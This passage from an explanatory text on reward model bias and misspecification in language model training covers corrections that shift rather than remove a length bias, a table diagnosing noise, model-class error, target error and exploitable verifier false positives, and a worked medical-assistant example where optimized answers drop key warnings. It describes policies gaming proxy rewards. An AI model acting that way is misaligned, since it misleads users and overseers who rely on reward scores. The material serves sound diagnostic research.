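| Short and overconfident | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Suppose one policy can write only either padded or accurate answers. Under strong optimization, it chooses padded answers before the change and accurate ones after it, so quality rises from 1 to 2. For another policy, which can write only either padded or overconfident answers, the same change causes a switch from padded to overconfident ones, and quality falls from 1 to 0.

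A test set with all three answers gives identical results for both policies. It shows that the length bonus is gone, but not which answers the policy will write, because that depends on the policy as well as the reward. Knowing the true quality of every answer wouldn't provide that information either.

The proof uses the same idea in a more general setting. It keeps the test set, the reward model, the correction and the true reward fixed, and changes only the starting policy. The correction succeeds with one starting policy. With the other three, depending on the policy, it improves quality but strengthens another bias, replaces one bias with another without improving quality, or overcorrects and lowers quality. Every test-set score is the same in all four cases.

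To tell the four outcomes apart, developers can optimize the policy once with the original reward and once with the corrected one, then measure how true quality and every other unwanted feature change between the two. If quality rises and none of those features changes, the correction worked. If quality falls and another feature changes, the bias has moved to that feature. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough, which follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes.

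The method still needs an anchor for true quality, and it compares only the features developers thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, using best-of-n or a short training run with two or more starting policies.

Published studies rarely show whether a correction removed a bias or only moved it. In one survey of 30 studies of bias corrections, none reported enough to tell. The same paper retested a published length correction on five reward models. On one set of prompts, the correction cut the average overall correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length preference had been in either direction. Best-of-n chooses among answers to the same prompt,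 so the relevant correlation is the one within each prompt, not the overall one.

### A worked diagnosis

The table matches each cause to the result that best reveals it.

| Cause | Telltale result | Remedy | Remedy that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Retrained reward models give the optimized answers lower scores | More labels of the same kind, ensembles | A new rubric |
| Model-class error | The original labellers disagree with the reward model, even after it gets many more labels | Another reward model, labels on the policy's own answers | More labels on old answers |
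| Target error | The original labellers approve of the answers but the anchor doesn't | New instructions, labellers, rubric or checks | More labels, a more accurate judge of the same rubric |
| Exploitable false positives in a verifier | Exact checks find more and more wrong answers among the accepted ones | Repairing the verifier, frequent exact checks | Gradient corrections, longer training |

The last row can overlap with the two above it because it describes how the policy uses an error rather than where the error came from. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors at once.

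A hypothetical company trains an assistant to answer questions about medicines. During training, the average score from its reward model rises by 2.4 points, but users complain that the answers are getting worse. Few answers reach the length limit, so truncation isn't the cause.

The easiest test is to edit existing answers and score them again. Extra length raises the score by 0.8 points, while deleting the most important warning lowers it by only 0.1. The company now knows that the reward model gives too little weight to warnings, but not why. Subtracting a length penalty would be premature because it might push the policy to drop more warnings.

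Next, the company trains a second reward model on separate labels from the same pool. The gain measured with this model is 1.9 points, so about 0.5 points of the original gain is noise. If the gain had been only 0.3 points, buying more labels would have been the obvious choice. The result is somewhat uncertain because both reward models use the same base model and may share noise from its pretraining.

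The company then repeats the training with reward models trained on only a tenth of the labels. The gap between the optimized and held-out models grows from 0.5 to 1.4 points, which suggests that limited labels cause the gap. This test requires several training runs but no new human judgements.

Next, the original labellers make new judgements on 200 pairs of answers from before and after training, and prefer the new answer in 85 percent of them. The second reward model's 1.9 points imply about 87 percent. The difference is smaller than the standard error of 2.5 percentage points, so there is no sign of model-class error. A small error could still exist, but detecting it would take thousands of comparisons.

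Finally, pharmacists judge the same 200 pairs and prefer the new answer in 43 percent. The fall from 85 percent is far too large to be chance, so the main problem is target error. It is less clear whether the answers are worse than before training, because 43 percent is only two standard errors below an even split.

To choose a remedy, the company gives the original labellers 50 of the pairs again, with a reference book and ten minutes for each pair. This time they prefer the new answer in 60 percent of the pairs. More time and information account for much of the difference, so providing both may be enough for many questions, with pharmacists handling the hardest ones. The company also adds a check that gives no credit to any answer without the key warning. It then does a short training run with the new reward, tracks length, confidence and missing warnings, and has pharmacists compare the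 results.

Mistaking misspecification for noise, or noise for misspecification, would be expensive. Suppose an ordinary label costs $1 and a pharmacist's label costs $20. If the company wrongly blamed noise, it might spend $50,000 on 50,000 more ordinary labels. At best, these would remove the 0.5 points of noise and leave a gap of about 2.2 points between the proxy and the pharmacists' judgement. The policy might also get worse, because a more precise reward model would push it harder towards answers that hurried labellers like.

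Now suppose the error really was noise, but the company blamed the labellers. The same $50,000 would buy only 2,500 pharmacist labels instead of 50,000 ordinary ones. The variance of the noise would be about twenty times as high, and the new reward model could easily be worse than the old one.

The second mistake is easier to catch. Reward models trained on so few labels would disagree widely, and the company could see this by training one more. After the first mistake, the reward models would agree more than before and the original labellers would still approve of the answers, so the company would discover the problem only by asking the pharmacists.
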